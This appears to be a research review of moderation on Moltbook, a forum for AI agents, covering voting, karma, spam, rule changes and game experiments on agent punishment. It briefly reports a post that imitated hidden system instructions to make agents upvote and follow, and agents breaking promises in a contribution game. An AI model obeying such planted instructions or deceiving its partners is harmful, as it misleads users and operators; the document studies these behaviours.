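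Reddit has since added penalties milder than a ban. In September, it stopped recommending posts and comments from accounts that had not verified or registered when asked. In October, it began testing a 12-hour pause for anyone who posts much the same thing in too many subreddits. Both would work on an agent forum. The first stays in place until an operator responds, as Wikipedia's indefinite blocks do.

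Reddit also wants language models to take over AutoModerator's enforcement. Its Rules Hub judges whether a post breaks the intent of a rule, and had been tried in over 700 subreddits by August, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Moderators still write the rules and can choose whether a violation leads to review or removal. Scott quotes a moderator who objected that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, and Reddit has promised to leave existing rules alone until the replacements have been shown to work.

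The largest change is to the API. Reddit stopped taking requests for public access on 31 October 2026 and will end the remaining public access in March 2027. Apps and bots must move to its Developer Platform, where Reddit can see who registered them and switch them off. This gives Reddit some of the control that Birch had over his simulator.

It doesn't reach agents that operate an ordinary web browser, as a person would. Huffman alluded to these agents in his announcement when he mentioned automation as one of the signs that might prompt a human check, adding "hi, web agents" (quoted in Techyes' *Reddit human verification bots crackdown*, 2026). Reddit has to identify them by how their accounts behave, and an agent that posts a few comments a day may give little evidence of automation.

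## Observed behaviour on Moltbook: votes, reputation and disapproval

Karma can help a moderator on Moltbook only if agents vote for good posts and against bad ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for signs of such voting in 40 days of public data. Between 27 January and 9 March 2026, their crawler (a program that copies a site's public records) collected 1,312,238 posts, 6.7 million comments and 108,490 agent profiles from 5,400 submolts. Moltbook's server returned only part of the deepest comment threads, so the researchers fetched 7,243 heavily discussed posts a second time to fill the gaps.

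### Votes that don't sort

According to the paper's table of votes, 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Posts received 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes in total, while all the comments together received only 1,084 downvotes. Downvotes made up 0.6% of the votes on Moltbook's posts, compared with the 10–20% of votes that Zerhoudi and colleagues give for Reddit.

The lack of comment votes matters because on Reddit they lift the best replies to the top of a thread. Zerhoudi and colleagues blame the checklist that agents run at each heartbeat, which had a step for commenting but, until March, none for voting.

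Researchers tested whether votes follow quality by calculating how closely a post's upvotes tracked its other features. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Upvotes had a correlation of 0.063 with word count and 0.018 with whether the post contained a link. Only the number of comments had a noticeable relationship with upvotes, at 0.317, probably because upvoted posts rise in the feed and more agents see them.

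This test is too weak to support Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that votes carry no signal about quality. Length and links are poor stand-ins for quality. A few extreme posts can also distort a straight-line correlation, and the most popular post had 7,858 upvotes while the median post had none. A better test would have people grade a sample of posts and compare the grades with the votes.

Agents may also have sorted posts by ignoring some of them. The largest submolt, m/general, held 63.4% of all posts, and 64.1% of its posts were automated posts minting crypto tokens, so this spam made up about 41% of the dataset. If most of those posts got no upvotes, agents were treating them correctly. Consistent with this, posts of ten words or fewer drew a response 16.6% of the time, compared with 84.8% for posts of 500 words or more. But a moderator can't learn much from a lack of response, since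 agents may ignore both dull posts and scams.

### Karma that votes don't explain

The paper reports some karma results twice with different values, and no table shows which are correct. It measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone holds the same amount and 1 if one member holds everything. The coefficient for karma is 0.966 in the text but 0.935 in a summary and a caption, and both values indicate extreme concentration. The median agent had 1 karma and the mean was 29.

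Upvotes were also unevenly distributed among posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

The correlation between an agent's karma and its activity was 0.050 in the text and 0.089 in a caption covering the 20 highest-karma agents. Such a weak correlation isn't a fault in itself, because if karma rose with activity, the accounts that flood the site would have the best reputations.

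The bigger problem is that some karma doesn't seem to come from votes. The top account had 235,000 karma and four posts. Even if each post had matched the most upvoted one in the dataset, together they would have earned about 31,000. The rest must have come from comments, posts the crawler didn't find, or something other than votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues think such accounts received their karma from outside the voting system, but they don't show how.

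*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public collections covering January and February. The highest karma score in the combined data was 14.6 million, more than three times all the upvotes that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted on posts and comments. If a forum gave privileges to accounts above some karma threshold, accounts like this one would be the first to qualify.

Agents with high karma tend to get more attention. Those with more than 1,000 karma got a response to 95.8% of their posts, and an average of 132 comments. Accounts with negative karma also got more attention than average, because provocative posts drew large numbers of automated comments. One such post showed 99,463 comments and two upvotes.

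Feng and colleagues also report that agents posted more after their most upvoted post, especially agents with high karma, and interpret this as a response to reward. Their comparison can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation. Activity on Moltbook fell steeply after the launch, so an agent's most upvoted post was likely to be an early one, with most of its other posts still to come.

### Discussion grows faster than approval

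De Marzo and colleagues followed the forum for much longer, to 6 October, and found many similarities with earlier research on human sites. A few posts attract most of the comments, and interest fades at a similar rate. A ten-hour-old post gets new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Threads get wider as they grow but hardly any deeper, and those with at least 25 comments have a median depth of three replies.

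On Moltbook, average upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes on average. On Reddit, it would have about ten times as many.

De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations and rejected them all:

- **Downvotes:** Large discussions might attract more of them. But only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes were downvotes, and subtracting them left the pattern unchanged.
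- **Author's standing:** Agents might vote for well-known authors, whatever the discussion. Upvotes did follow the author's karma more closely than the size of the discussion (rank correlations of 0.483 and 0.321), but the pattern held among authors with low, middling and high karma.
- **Timing:** Votes might stop arriving before comments do. After a day, posts already had 99.4% of the upvotes and 98.3% of the comments they would have after three days, so there was little room for a gap to open.
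- **Argument:** Quarrels might draw replies without approval. Discussions with more agreement than disagreement showed the pattern slightly more strongly, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

A post's votes are linked to its author's karma partly because that karma includes those votes. Earlier votes also influence human voters. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an experiment on a human site in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

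A long thread on Moltbook is weaker evidence of approval than a long thread on Reddit, so a feed that ranked posts by comments would promote many that few agents had endorsed. The statistics that resemble those of human forums don't show that moderation works, because De Marzo and colleagues excluded posts flooded with spam from those calculations.

### Three searches for disapproval

Agents that don't downvote might still object in words. Three studies looked for this and reached different conclusions, largely because they counted different things.

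In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed a post as urging action if it contained any term from a list that included "use", "run", "should" and "how to". By this measure, 18.4% of posts urged action. They counted a reply as norm enforcement if it contained terms such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". These replies were more common under posts that urged action. Supportive replies were slightly less common there, and hostile replies were rare under both kinds of post.

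This result is hard to interpret because it relies on word lists. "I use a notes file" would count as urging action, and "this makes it less risky" could count as a warning. A post about running commands will also attract talk of risk whether or not anyone disapproves. The paper shows the difference in a chart without giving exact rates. The sample also has few comments, one for every seven posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues collected five per post.

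Feng and colleagues studied a clearer offence, token-minting posts, which follow a fixed format called the mbc-20 protocol. These posts made up 57.2% of the dataset and 96% of posts on 9 February. The researchers searched 160 submolts that had at least 100 posts and no declared interest in crypto, looking for posts in ordinary language that discussed the protocol.

Minting posts had appeared in 47 of these submolts. Members discussed the protocol in 30 of the 47 and complained at least once in 21 of those. They also discussed it in another 60 submolts where no minting posts had appeared, and complained in half of them. Of 886 posts discussing the protocol, a language model labelled 217 as strong complaints and 88 as mild ones, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs".

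When quiet submolts are included, these rates fall to 45% for the invaded submolts and 27% for the others, counting any submolt with at least one complaint. Across the site, there were 305 complaints, compared with roughly 600,000 minting posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that agents enforce norms. They relied on the missing downvotes and on a model that classifies how one message relates to another. The model classified 0.01% of cases as disagreement and 64.55% as having no argumentative connection. But its training data came from human debates and social media, so it may misclassify agents' messages. For example, it might not count a warning to check code before running it as disagreement.

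| Study | What counted as disapproval | Where it looked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | Warning words | Replies | More common under posts urging action |
| Feng and colleagues | Complaints about minting posts | New posts in 160 submolts | 305 complaints, in 51 submolts |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Downvotes and disagreement with the previous message | Votes and replies | Almost none |

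The results are compatible. Agents sometimes wrote posts complaining about spam, which a search for disagreement in replies would miss. Some of the cautionary replies that Manik and Wang found may just have been advice.

### Complaints without a cost

Complaining doesn't take anything away from the offender, though Feng and colleagues describe the complaints as agents actively enforcing norms. The minting accounts kept their karma, their place in the feed and their ability to post. Many were probably running scripts that never read what other members wrote, in which case no complaint could have changed what they did.

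Downvoting was the one small penalty members could impose, and they almost never used it. Reluctance to express hostility may be part of the reason. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) used a program to detect emotions in posts from the first 12 days. Anger was the strongest emotion in only 63 posts, or 0.03%. The researchers suggest this may be because developers train the models to avoid hostile language. Feng and colleagues similarly found that agents tended to drop out of an exchange when they met hostile content.

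Some criticism did catch on. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents coined the insult "LinkedIn Molty" for members who wrote generic, inauthentic posts. A post arguing that Moltbook was broken and rewarded reaction over truth got 728 upvotes and 4,440 comments. Ridicule can restrain people who care about their standing. For it to restrain an agent, the agent would have to read it and relate it to its own posts, and even then its operator's instructions might require the same generic style.

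### How much harm, and from how many accounts

Two studies used almost the same categories to measure harmful content. Toxic posts contain insults or harassment. Manipulative posts pressure readers through flattery, fear or demands for obedience. Malicious posts involve scams, stolen credentials or other abuse.

| | Zerhoudi and colleagues | *When Agents Talk* |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 2.49 million posts and comments | 228,684 posts |
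| Period | 27 January to 9 March | 28 January to 13 February |
| Toxic | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Manipulative | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Malicious | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| All harmful | 27.6% | 18.3% |

The manipulative category accounts for most of the harm in both studies but is also the least reliable. Staff at 10a Labs, which produced *When Agents Talk*, checked about 400 of their language model's labels and disagreed most often about manipulation. They warn that the category may be too broad.

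The estimates of malicious content differ almost fivefold. Zerhoudi and colleagues started with hand-labelled posts from *Humans welcome to observe* (2026), a study of material from before 1 February, and gave every other item the label of the labelled group it most resembled. This method marked 48% of all economic content as malicious, but it may mislabel an honest post about tokens because scams cover the same subject. For *When Agents Talk*, a security specialist reviewed the posts flagged as malicious. Its 1.5% is the safer figure for posts, although it excludes comments, where scammers may be more active.

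A few accounts produced much of the harmful content. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, ten of 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of the harmful items. *When Agents Talk* traces 7,179 posts on 31 January, equal to about 17% of the harmful posts in its sample, to two accounts that one operator probably controlled, Hackerclaw and thehackerman. At its peak, Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute.

Some messages in this flood tried to manipulate votes. One offered "Karma for Karma", and another imitated hidden system instructions, with fake commands to upvote and follow. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* also names TheHackerMan among the most prolific manipulators. Michael Riegler, a researcher at Simula, says these agents' operators had instructed them to behave that way.

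Account bans and rate limits work better when abuse is this concentrated, at least until the operator registers again. But concentration varies by type of abuse. *When Agents Talk* reports that two accounts posted all of the roughly 207 messages in a trading-signal scam, while 112 accounts posted crypto scam links, about one message each. Banning two accounts would have interrupted the first scam, but stopping the second would require blocking the links.

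Repetition doesn't reliably identify harmful authors. The most prolific harmful author in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data mostly posted near-copies of the same text, which a duplicate filter could catch. The eighth most prolific wrote 13,285 harmful items with little repetition and stayed closer to the subject of each thread.

Five of the ten accounts are very similar. Between 63% and 66% of each account's output was harmful, each had 11,000 to 13,400 upvotes, and their comments were about equally repetitive. One operator could be running all five, although Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded from X accounts that Moltbook has no bot farms. If one operator was running them, a penalty on that operator would have affected the source of 11% of the harmful content.

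Members rarely downvoted any of this. The ten authors received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, and 165 of those downvotes went to a single account whose output was 99% harmful. The upvotes largely reflect volume, since the ten wrote about 276,000 posts and comments and averaged roughly 0.3 upvotes on each, compared with 0.5 across the site. Harmful posts may still get more attention than others. *Agents in the Wild*, which covers nine days, found that adversarial posts drew six times the engagement of normal ones.

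### The months under Meta

Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawl ended the day before Meta bought Moltbook, and the other studies of harm and disapproval stopped collecting data earlier. Their figures come from a forum that has since changed owners and lost many of its members. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that.

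Their data cover the first seven months under Meta, and the unusual relation between upvotes and comments persisted. Downvotes seem to have become even rarer. They were 0.6% of votes on posts in the first 40 days and 0.31% over the whole eight months, so if the two crawls are comparable, the share after the first 40 days must have been below 0.31%. These figures give no sign that votes began to curb bad posts after the sale.

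Other researchers have collected data from this period for different purposes. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), a study of how language differs between submolts, uses 3.11 million posts up to 6 May. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit, uses 3.25 million posts up to 31 July.

If both collections were complete, Moltbook would have gained only about 1,700 posts a day between those dates. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that it was still gaining around 10,000 a day in October, after a slow decline. The collections differ more in comments, with 1.7 million in the first and 17.7 million in the second. A study that searched the smaller collection for objections would miss most replies.

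### What a crawl leaves out

A crawler records what an account posted but not how the post came about. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* notes that researchers generally don't know an agent's model, prompt, memory or tools. A complaint about spam is therefore weak evidence of how agents respond to bad conduct, since an operator may have typed it or used the persona file to tell the agent to make such complaints.

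The vote totals are similarly incomplete because they don't show who voted. The unexplained karma scores would fit the prediction that operators can easily inflate their own agents' votes, but the vote totals can't confirm it.

Moltbook also removes posts, so later crawls miss them. Chen and colleagues measured the removals by comparing crawls from 9 and 16 February. In the week between, 57,093 posts disappeared, and 86.8% of them matched keywords for spam. The researchers attribute the removals to Moltbook. Among posts from 7 to 9 February, the share of spam fell from 62.6% to 1.0% after the clean-up.

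*When Agents Talk* probably describes the forum after much of this clean-up. It uses data collected on 12 and 13 February, and its 228,684 posts are very close to the number that Chen and colleagues' figures imply had survived by then. Its percentages of harm would then apply to the posts Moltbook had left up, and anyone judging the moderators would also need to know what they took down.

Sanctions on accounts are even harder to see. When an account stops posting, the public record may look the same whether Moltbook banned it, its operator lost interest, or the computer running it broke down. Most of Moltbook's early members soon stopped posting, and these studies can't show how many did so because of a moderator's action.

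## Before and after: changes to Moltbook's rules

Moltbook changed its rules at least six times in its first five weeks. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared agents' behaviour before and after each change, and concluded that hard constraints work on agents while soft guidance does not. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because in most cases something other than the rule could have caused the change in behaviour. If they are right, a forum should rely on limits its server enforces and expect little from rules that agents only read.

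### How the researchers dated the changes

Moltbook publishes three text files for agents: the skill file, which they read when they join, the heartbeat file, and a rules file added later. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, saved 41 copies of these files between 30 January and 5 March: 27 of the skill file, 12 of the heartbeat file and two of the rules file. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared each copy with the next and found six changes that mattered. They compared activity in the seven days before and after each change, but had only four days of data after the last one.

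| Date | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Comment cap of 100 a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Heartbeat task every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.91 to 3.96 |
| 14 February | No crypto promotion in m/general | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
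| 25 February | Maths puzzle before a post appears; looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat checklist | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The archived files show only the rules Moltbook published. Moltbook could have announced a cap without enforcing it, or changed what its server allowed without updating the files. The dates are approximate because each change happened at some point between two archived copies.

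Each new rule applied to every agent at once, so there was no control group, and anything else that happened that week could look like an effect of the rule. The weeks also overlap. The week after the faster heartbeat includes the start of the first-day caps, and the week before the new checklist is nearly the same as the week after the puzzle.

The largest disturbance was a wave of token minting. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from Moltbook's first 61 days and classed 62.8% of them as token operations. At the peak, on 9 February, Moltbook received 371,221 posts, nearly all of them token operations, and 73,750 accounts posted for the first time. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a highest daily count of 148,897, on 11 or 12 February. Their crawler probably missed much of the wave, so changes in what it captured could also be mistaken for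 changes in behaviour.

### The comment cap

The 31 January cap had no visible effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that a later influx of new agents hid its effect. The forum also had hardly any normal period for comparison, since it was three days old and about to go offline.

Accounts that broke the cap are better evidence of whether Moltbook enforced it. *The Moltbook Illusion*, by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, reports that four accounts produced 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those in the first part of the dataset. They posted 118,199 of them on 5 February, an average of 29,550 per account, nearly 300 times the daily cap. Another account, FiverrClawOfficial, wrote 6,705 comments, most often three seconds apart. Unless Moltbook had dropped the cap or exempted these accounts, its server wasn't enforcing the cap.

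The 32.4% share is less certain. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded 2.2 million comments on the busiest day that week, and Ayan recorded 4.4 million on 5 February. The four accounts wrote about 5% of the day's comments based on the first total, or 3% based on the second, unless Li's crawler also missed many of their comments.

Li thinks one person ran all four accounts. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, their comments were a median of 12 seconds apart. Their wording was more varied than that of other accounts, which Li admits counts against a single operator, although someone using varied prompts could produce both patterns. An enforced cap of 100 comments per account per day would have limited the four to 400 that day, and the operator would have needed nearly 1,200 accounts to match their actual total.

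The four accounts' share of comments then fell to 0.5%. The paper's abstract attributes the drop to an intervention by Moltbook, but the paper doesn't describe one, so the accounts' operator may simply have stopped.

Moltbook's posting limit seems to have had similar gaps. Smithery, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, hosts an undated copy of Moltbook's instructions with limits of one post every 30 minutes, 50 comments an hour and 100 requests a minute. The post limit would allow 48 posts a day. But the most prolific poster in Ayan's data averaged 168 a day for two months, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* recorded an account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about 426 times a day.

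The limit on requests does appear to be real, since Ayan had to collect data within it. But like IRC's flood limit, it protects the server without restraining spammers much. The busiest of the four accounts wrote 46,074 comments, nearly all in one day, which is only about 32 a minute.

### The faster heartbeat

The share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% after 5 February, and the median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds. More posts should get comments if agents visit eight times as often, but Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that posts multiplied faster than comments.

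The minting wave may account for most of this. Over the two months Ayan studied, 61.3% of ordinary posts received a comment, compared with 8.2% of token posts. If token posts made up 55% of all posts in the week after the change, which is plausible, then at those rates 32% of all posts that week would have received a comment.

The time a post waits for its first comment is also a poor test of the new interval. Early in February, about 15,000 agents were active each day. Even if each looked at the forum only once every four hours, one of them would arrive about every second. Measuring how often individual agents returned would have been more informative.

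### First-day caps for new agents

From 8 February, the rules file limited agents in their first 24 hours to three posts, 20 comments and one new submolt. The average number of posts and comments on an agent's first day fell by 88%. Nearly all the fall was in comments, which dropped from about 29 per agent to 0.4. Posts fell only slightly, from 3.78 to 3.57.

New agents could not have averaged 3.57 posts if the server had refused each one's fourth post. The researchers may have counted from an agent's first appearance instead of its registration, in which case some agents would already have been past their first 24 hours. Otherwise, Moltbook wasn't fully enforcing the cap on posts.

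The fall in average comments from 29 to 0.4 is also suspiciously large, because agents could still write 20. The cap could have caused the whole fall only if a few newcomers had been writing nearly all the comments, which is possible, given that a few accounts flooded the forum on 5 February. But the kind of newcomer had also changed. The minting wave peaked the day after the caps began, and accounts that join to mint tokens have little reason to comment. Of the accounts that posted during Ayan's two months, 63.7% posted only token operations.

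The number of new agents in the week rose from 24,478 to 68,629. Their combined first-day posts rose from about 93,000 to 245,000, although each agent posted slightly less on average. In theory, operators will respond to caps on each account by opening more accounts, which would produce an increase like this. But the minting wave would probably have brought in new accounts even without caps.

Newcomers' combined first-day posts and comments fell by two-thirds, from about 806,000 to 272,000, even though there were many more newcomers. The caps were worth having if they caused even half of that fall.

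### The ban on crypto promotion

On 14 February, Moltbook added a line to its skill file: "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general." Zerhoudi and colleagues call this a content filter, but they quote only the instruction and don't show that the server blocked anything, so their evidence shows only written guidance.

Crypto posts in m/general fell by 83%, but that figure probably overstates how much agents obeyed the ban, because other posts fell almost as much. The figures imply that posts the ban didn't cover fell from about 35,300 a day to 7,500, a drop of 79%. As a result, crypto's share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, or 4.8 percentage points.

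If crypto posts had also fallen by 79%, there would have been about 5,100 a day afterwards, but there were 4,167. With the other posts as a rough control group, the ban reduced crypto posts by about 18%, not 83%.

Even 18% may be too high or too low. The counts depend on when the crawler visited, because Moltbook was also removing the spam posts that Chen and colleagues found missing. The ban may also have reached existing members slowly, because they copied the skill file when they joined and may have kept using the old version. Agents fetch only the heartbeat file at each visit.

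The crypto share of m/general had fallen to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, then jumped to 53.1% the following week. The ban didn't stop this surge, and the researchers found no file change that lifted the ban.

### The puzzle meant for machines

Each new post has "pending" status, and isn't supposed to be publicly visible, until the agent solves Moltbook's maths puzzle.

A person who types posts by hand can use a script to send the puzzle to a language model, and a spammer's agent can solve it like any other agent. The puzzle could stop simple scripts that don't use a language model, which probably produce much of the minting spam.

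Zerhoudi and colleagues date the puzzle to 25 February, when it appeared in an archived skill file. In the following week, posts rose by 160% and the share Moltbook flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The researchers concluded that the puzzle left posts stuck in pending without reducing spam.

But the puzzle was almost certainly running earlier. A news article described it on 18 February, and in the week before 25 February, 60.3% of posts already had verified status, 28.7% were pending and 10.9% had failed. The comparison therefore doesn't measure what happened when the puzzle began. The new skill file also loosened the rules on following other agents, which had included an instruction to "be VERY selective". The researchers think this change helped spam to spread.

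After 25 February, 66.8% of posts were pending and 27.6% were verified. Verified posts rose 19%, from about 7,300 a day to 8,700, while total posts rose 160%. If pending posts really were hidden, the puzzle kept most of the surge from being seen, a much better result than the researchers' conclusion suggests.

The researchers' crawler collected pending posts through Moltbook's public interface, so agents may have been able to read them too.

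Hiding a minting post may also do little to discourage its author. Ayan explains that a program outside Moltbook scans posts for minting commands and credits tokens to the accounts that posted them. If that program can read pending posts, a script gets its tokens without solving the puzzle. Moltbook could prevent this by keeping each post off its public interface until the agent has solved the puzzle.

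### The redesigned heartbeat

Around 1 March, Moltbook replaced its eight-step heartbeat checklist with a four-step one. Replying to comments on the agent's own posts became the first priority. In the same file, Moltbook asked agents to upvote whatever they genuinely enjoyed and told them, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while."

Posts fell by 48%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute directly to that sentence. They count it among the structural constraints that work, but it is written guidance, so an agent could ignore it and still post.

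The effect is hard to measure. The researchers divided their data at 5 March, when the Wayback Machine first saved the new file, so the "before" period may include four days under the new checklist. That period also coincides with the surge in posting that followed 25 February. Posting later fell to 17,616 posts a day, still well above the 12,176 a day before the surge, so it may simply have been returning to normal.

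Crypto posts seem to have fallen more than others. If their share of m/general was typical of the whole site, they fell by about 54% and other posts by 40%. An account that only runs a minting script would probably never have read the new sentence, so something else must have reduced its posting. That may have reduced other agents' posting too.

The other new instructions had little effect in the four days available. Authors took part in 12.7% of threads on their own posts, down from 13.1%. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

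These figures are evidence against another of the researchers' conclusions, that agents ignore advice until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. Agents voted about as often after upvoting became a step as they had before. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that four days may be too short to judge.

### The restart of early February

After Moltbook's early shutdown, each agent's operator had to reconnect it. Li used the order in which accounts returned to test whether posting rhythm can distinguish autonomous agents from human-prompted ones.

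The method measures how much the gaps between an account's posts vary, by dividing their standard deviation by their average. Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 of 55,932 accounts had posted the necessary five times. Of these, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

Li relied on the restart to validate this classification because neither the content of posts nor the profiles of their owners matched it. Li took the 87.7% share of irregular accounts in the first six hours as confirmation, reasoning that people actively prompting their agents would notice the outage and reconnect first.

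But the outage makes timing irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, apart from one gap of 44 hours while the forum is offline. With 20 normal gaps and one long one, the average gap is 5.9 hours and the standard deviation is 8.5, giving a score of 1.44. Li's method would class this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. All accounts that posted before the outage and returned soon after it have such a gap, while accounts that joined later don't. The published method doesn't mention removing the gap.

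Another result in the paper fits this explanation. When Li looked only at posts from 3 to 6 February, which excludes the long gap, 47.9% of accounts appeared autonomous, compared with 9.2% around the time of the shutdown. Li interprets this as a sign that timer-driven agents returned before people did, which contradicts the paper's main account of the restart.

Other details don't match either. Li compares the 87.7% with an overall figure of 36.9%, but elsewhere in the paper the share of irregular accounts is 54.8%. The stated times of the shutdown and restart are about 68 hours apart, not 44, and the dataset contains comments from 2 February, when the forum was supposedly offline. Li reports working under extreme time pressure and says errors may remain.

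*Autoreflection* (2026) objects more generally that irregular timing doesn't prove a person is writing. An agent's timing can become irregular because another member mentions it, the laptop it runs on shuts down, or its operator runs out of credit with the model supplier. Moderators could still use regular timing to identify some automated accounts. It is strong evidence of automation because hardly anyone could post exactly on the half-hour day and night for a week.

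The restart may be better evidence of who returns when a forum makes everyone reconnect. Li found that promotional posts rose from 20.1% before the shutdown to 28.0% in the first days after it, while casual social posts fell by 59.8%. Operators with something to sell had the most reason to come back quickly. Promotion was already increasing before the shutdown, so the restart may not have caused all of the rise. Still, regularly requiring operators to reconnect their agents would probably be better at removing abandoned agents than at removing spammers.

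### Enforced limits and written guidance

Among the six changes, hard constraints did not consistently work better than soft guidance. The comment cap was supposed to be a hard limit, yet accounts exceeded it hundreds of times over. The largest fall in posting that Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to a single change followed a piece of soft guidance, a sentence in a text file.

The clearest lesson about rate limits is that a forum can publish a cap without enforcing it. The first-day caps are the best evidence that limits can reduce activity on Moltbook, but the newcomers changed at the same time. Nobody has yet measured how spam on Moltbook changes when the server reliably refuses every comment above a daily cap.

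Written guidance probably influences some agents, but the size of the effect is unknown. Every example posting command in the 41 archived files used m/general, which may help explain why most posts went there, although many of those posts were minting spam. The skill file also suggested topics, such as asking for advice on a tricky problem. Li found that only 2.46% of posts matched these suggestions, and some of those agents might have chosen the same topics anyway.

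Ayan found that only 3.7% of posting accounts published both token operations and ordinary posts. If most of the minting accounts run fixed scripts that never read the guidance, rewording it would leave most of Moltbook's posts unchanged, and only server enforcement could reduce their number.

Moltbook could measure both effects by giving a new instruction file to a random half of its operators and enforcing a new cap on a separately chosen random half. All of an operator's accounts would need the same treatment, so that the operator couldn't move spam from a restricted account to an unrestricted one. A minting wave or a sudden loss of members would affect all the groups alike, so Moltbook could attribute the remaining differences to the wording or the cap.

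## Experiments on how agents respond to rules, penalties and supervision

Researchers working with small groups of agents can set the rules and change them one at a time. Most of their experiments are economic games or shared tasks, but two took place on Moltbook.

### Do agents pay to punish?

A public-goods game tests whether players will contribute to something that benefits everyone when each would earn more by leaving it to the others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven agents play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the tokens in the pool by 1.6 and divided them equally. If all seven agents shared a pool, each token an agent contributed returned 0.23 tokens to that agent and 1.6 to the group as a whole.

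Agents also chose between two groups each round. In one group, members received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or penalize each other after seeing everyone's contributions. Each token spent added one token to another member's earnings or removed three. Each member earned 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
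|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. GPT-4o almost never punished, yet its groups earned more in total than those of any other model. Their cooperation can't have depended on actual punishment, though the threat of it may have helped. Because agents chose their own group, the study can't show what effect the sanctions themselves had.

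Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. The table partly supports this: o1-mini mostly free-rode, but o3-mini at medium reasoning steadily contributed about half its tokens.

Agents also seem reluctant to make punishment part of their own rules. In 30 trials reported in *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt. They never proposed that members give up something of their own to penalise an offender. Whenever they suggested penalties, they left it to an administrator to impose them.

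In other settings, agents punish readily. In *Outraged AI* (2025), Liu, Dai and colleagues showed an agent how one player had divided 30 points with another. The agent had 10 points and could accept the division or spend up to 9 of them to wipe out the first player's earnings. All four models punished more often than people did and were less deterred when punishing took more points. Their punishment rose sharply even at a split of 16 to 14.

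DeepSeek-V3 took part in both studies. It punished more than people did when the only alternative was to accept, but when it could either reward or punish, it punished only about once for every 20 rewards. An agent's options may therefore matter more than its general willingness to punish. This could help explain why agents on Moltbook rarely downvote. If a heartbeat step asked them to judge each post acceptable or unacceptable, they might raise many more objections, though some would be unfair. Liu and colleagues also found that asking agents to rate their emotions made them punish more, so small changes to such a step could make agents much stricter.

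### Do penalties change what agents do?

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave one of five agents, the manager, the power to punish. The agents received 20 tokens each round, again with a multiplier of 1.6. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment, and each token spent took three from the target.

Grok 3 contributed something 16% of the time without a manager and every time with one. Qwen Plus's rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, but it continued to break promises about how much it would give. The researchers credit the manager, but only agents in the managed groups could talk to each other. In another experiment, letting agents talk without a manager raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so conversation could account for most of the improvement.

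The results also varied a lot, and each set-up had only five trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment without a manager or communication, but only 55.5% of the time in another with apparently the same conditions.

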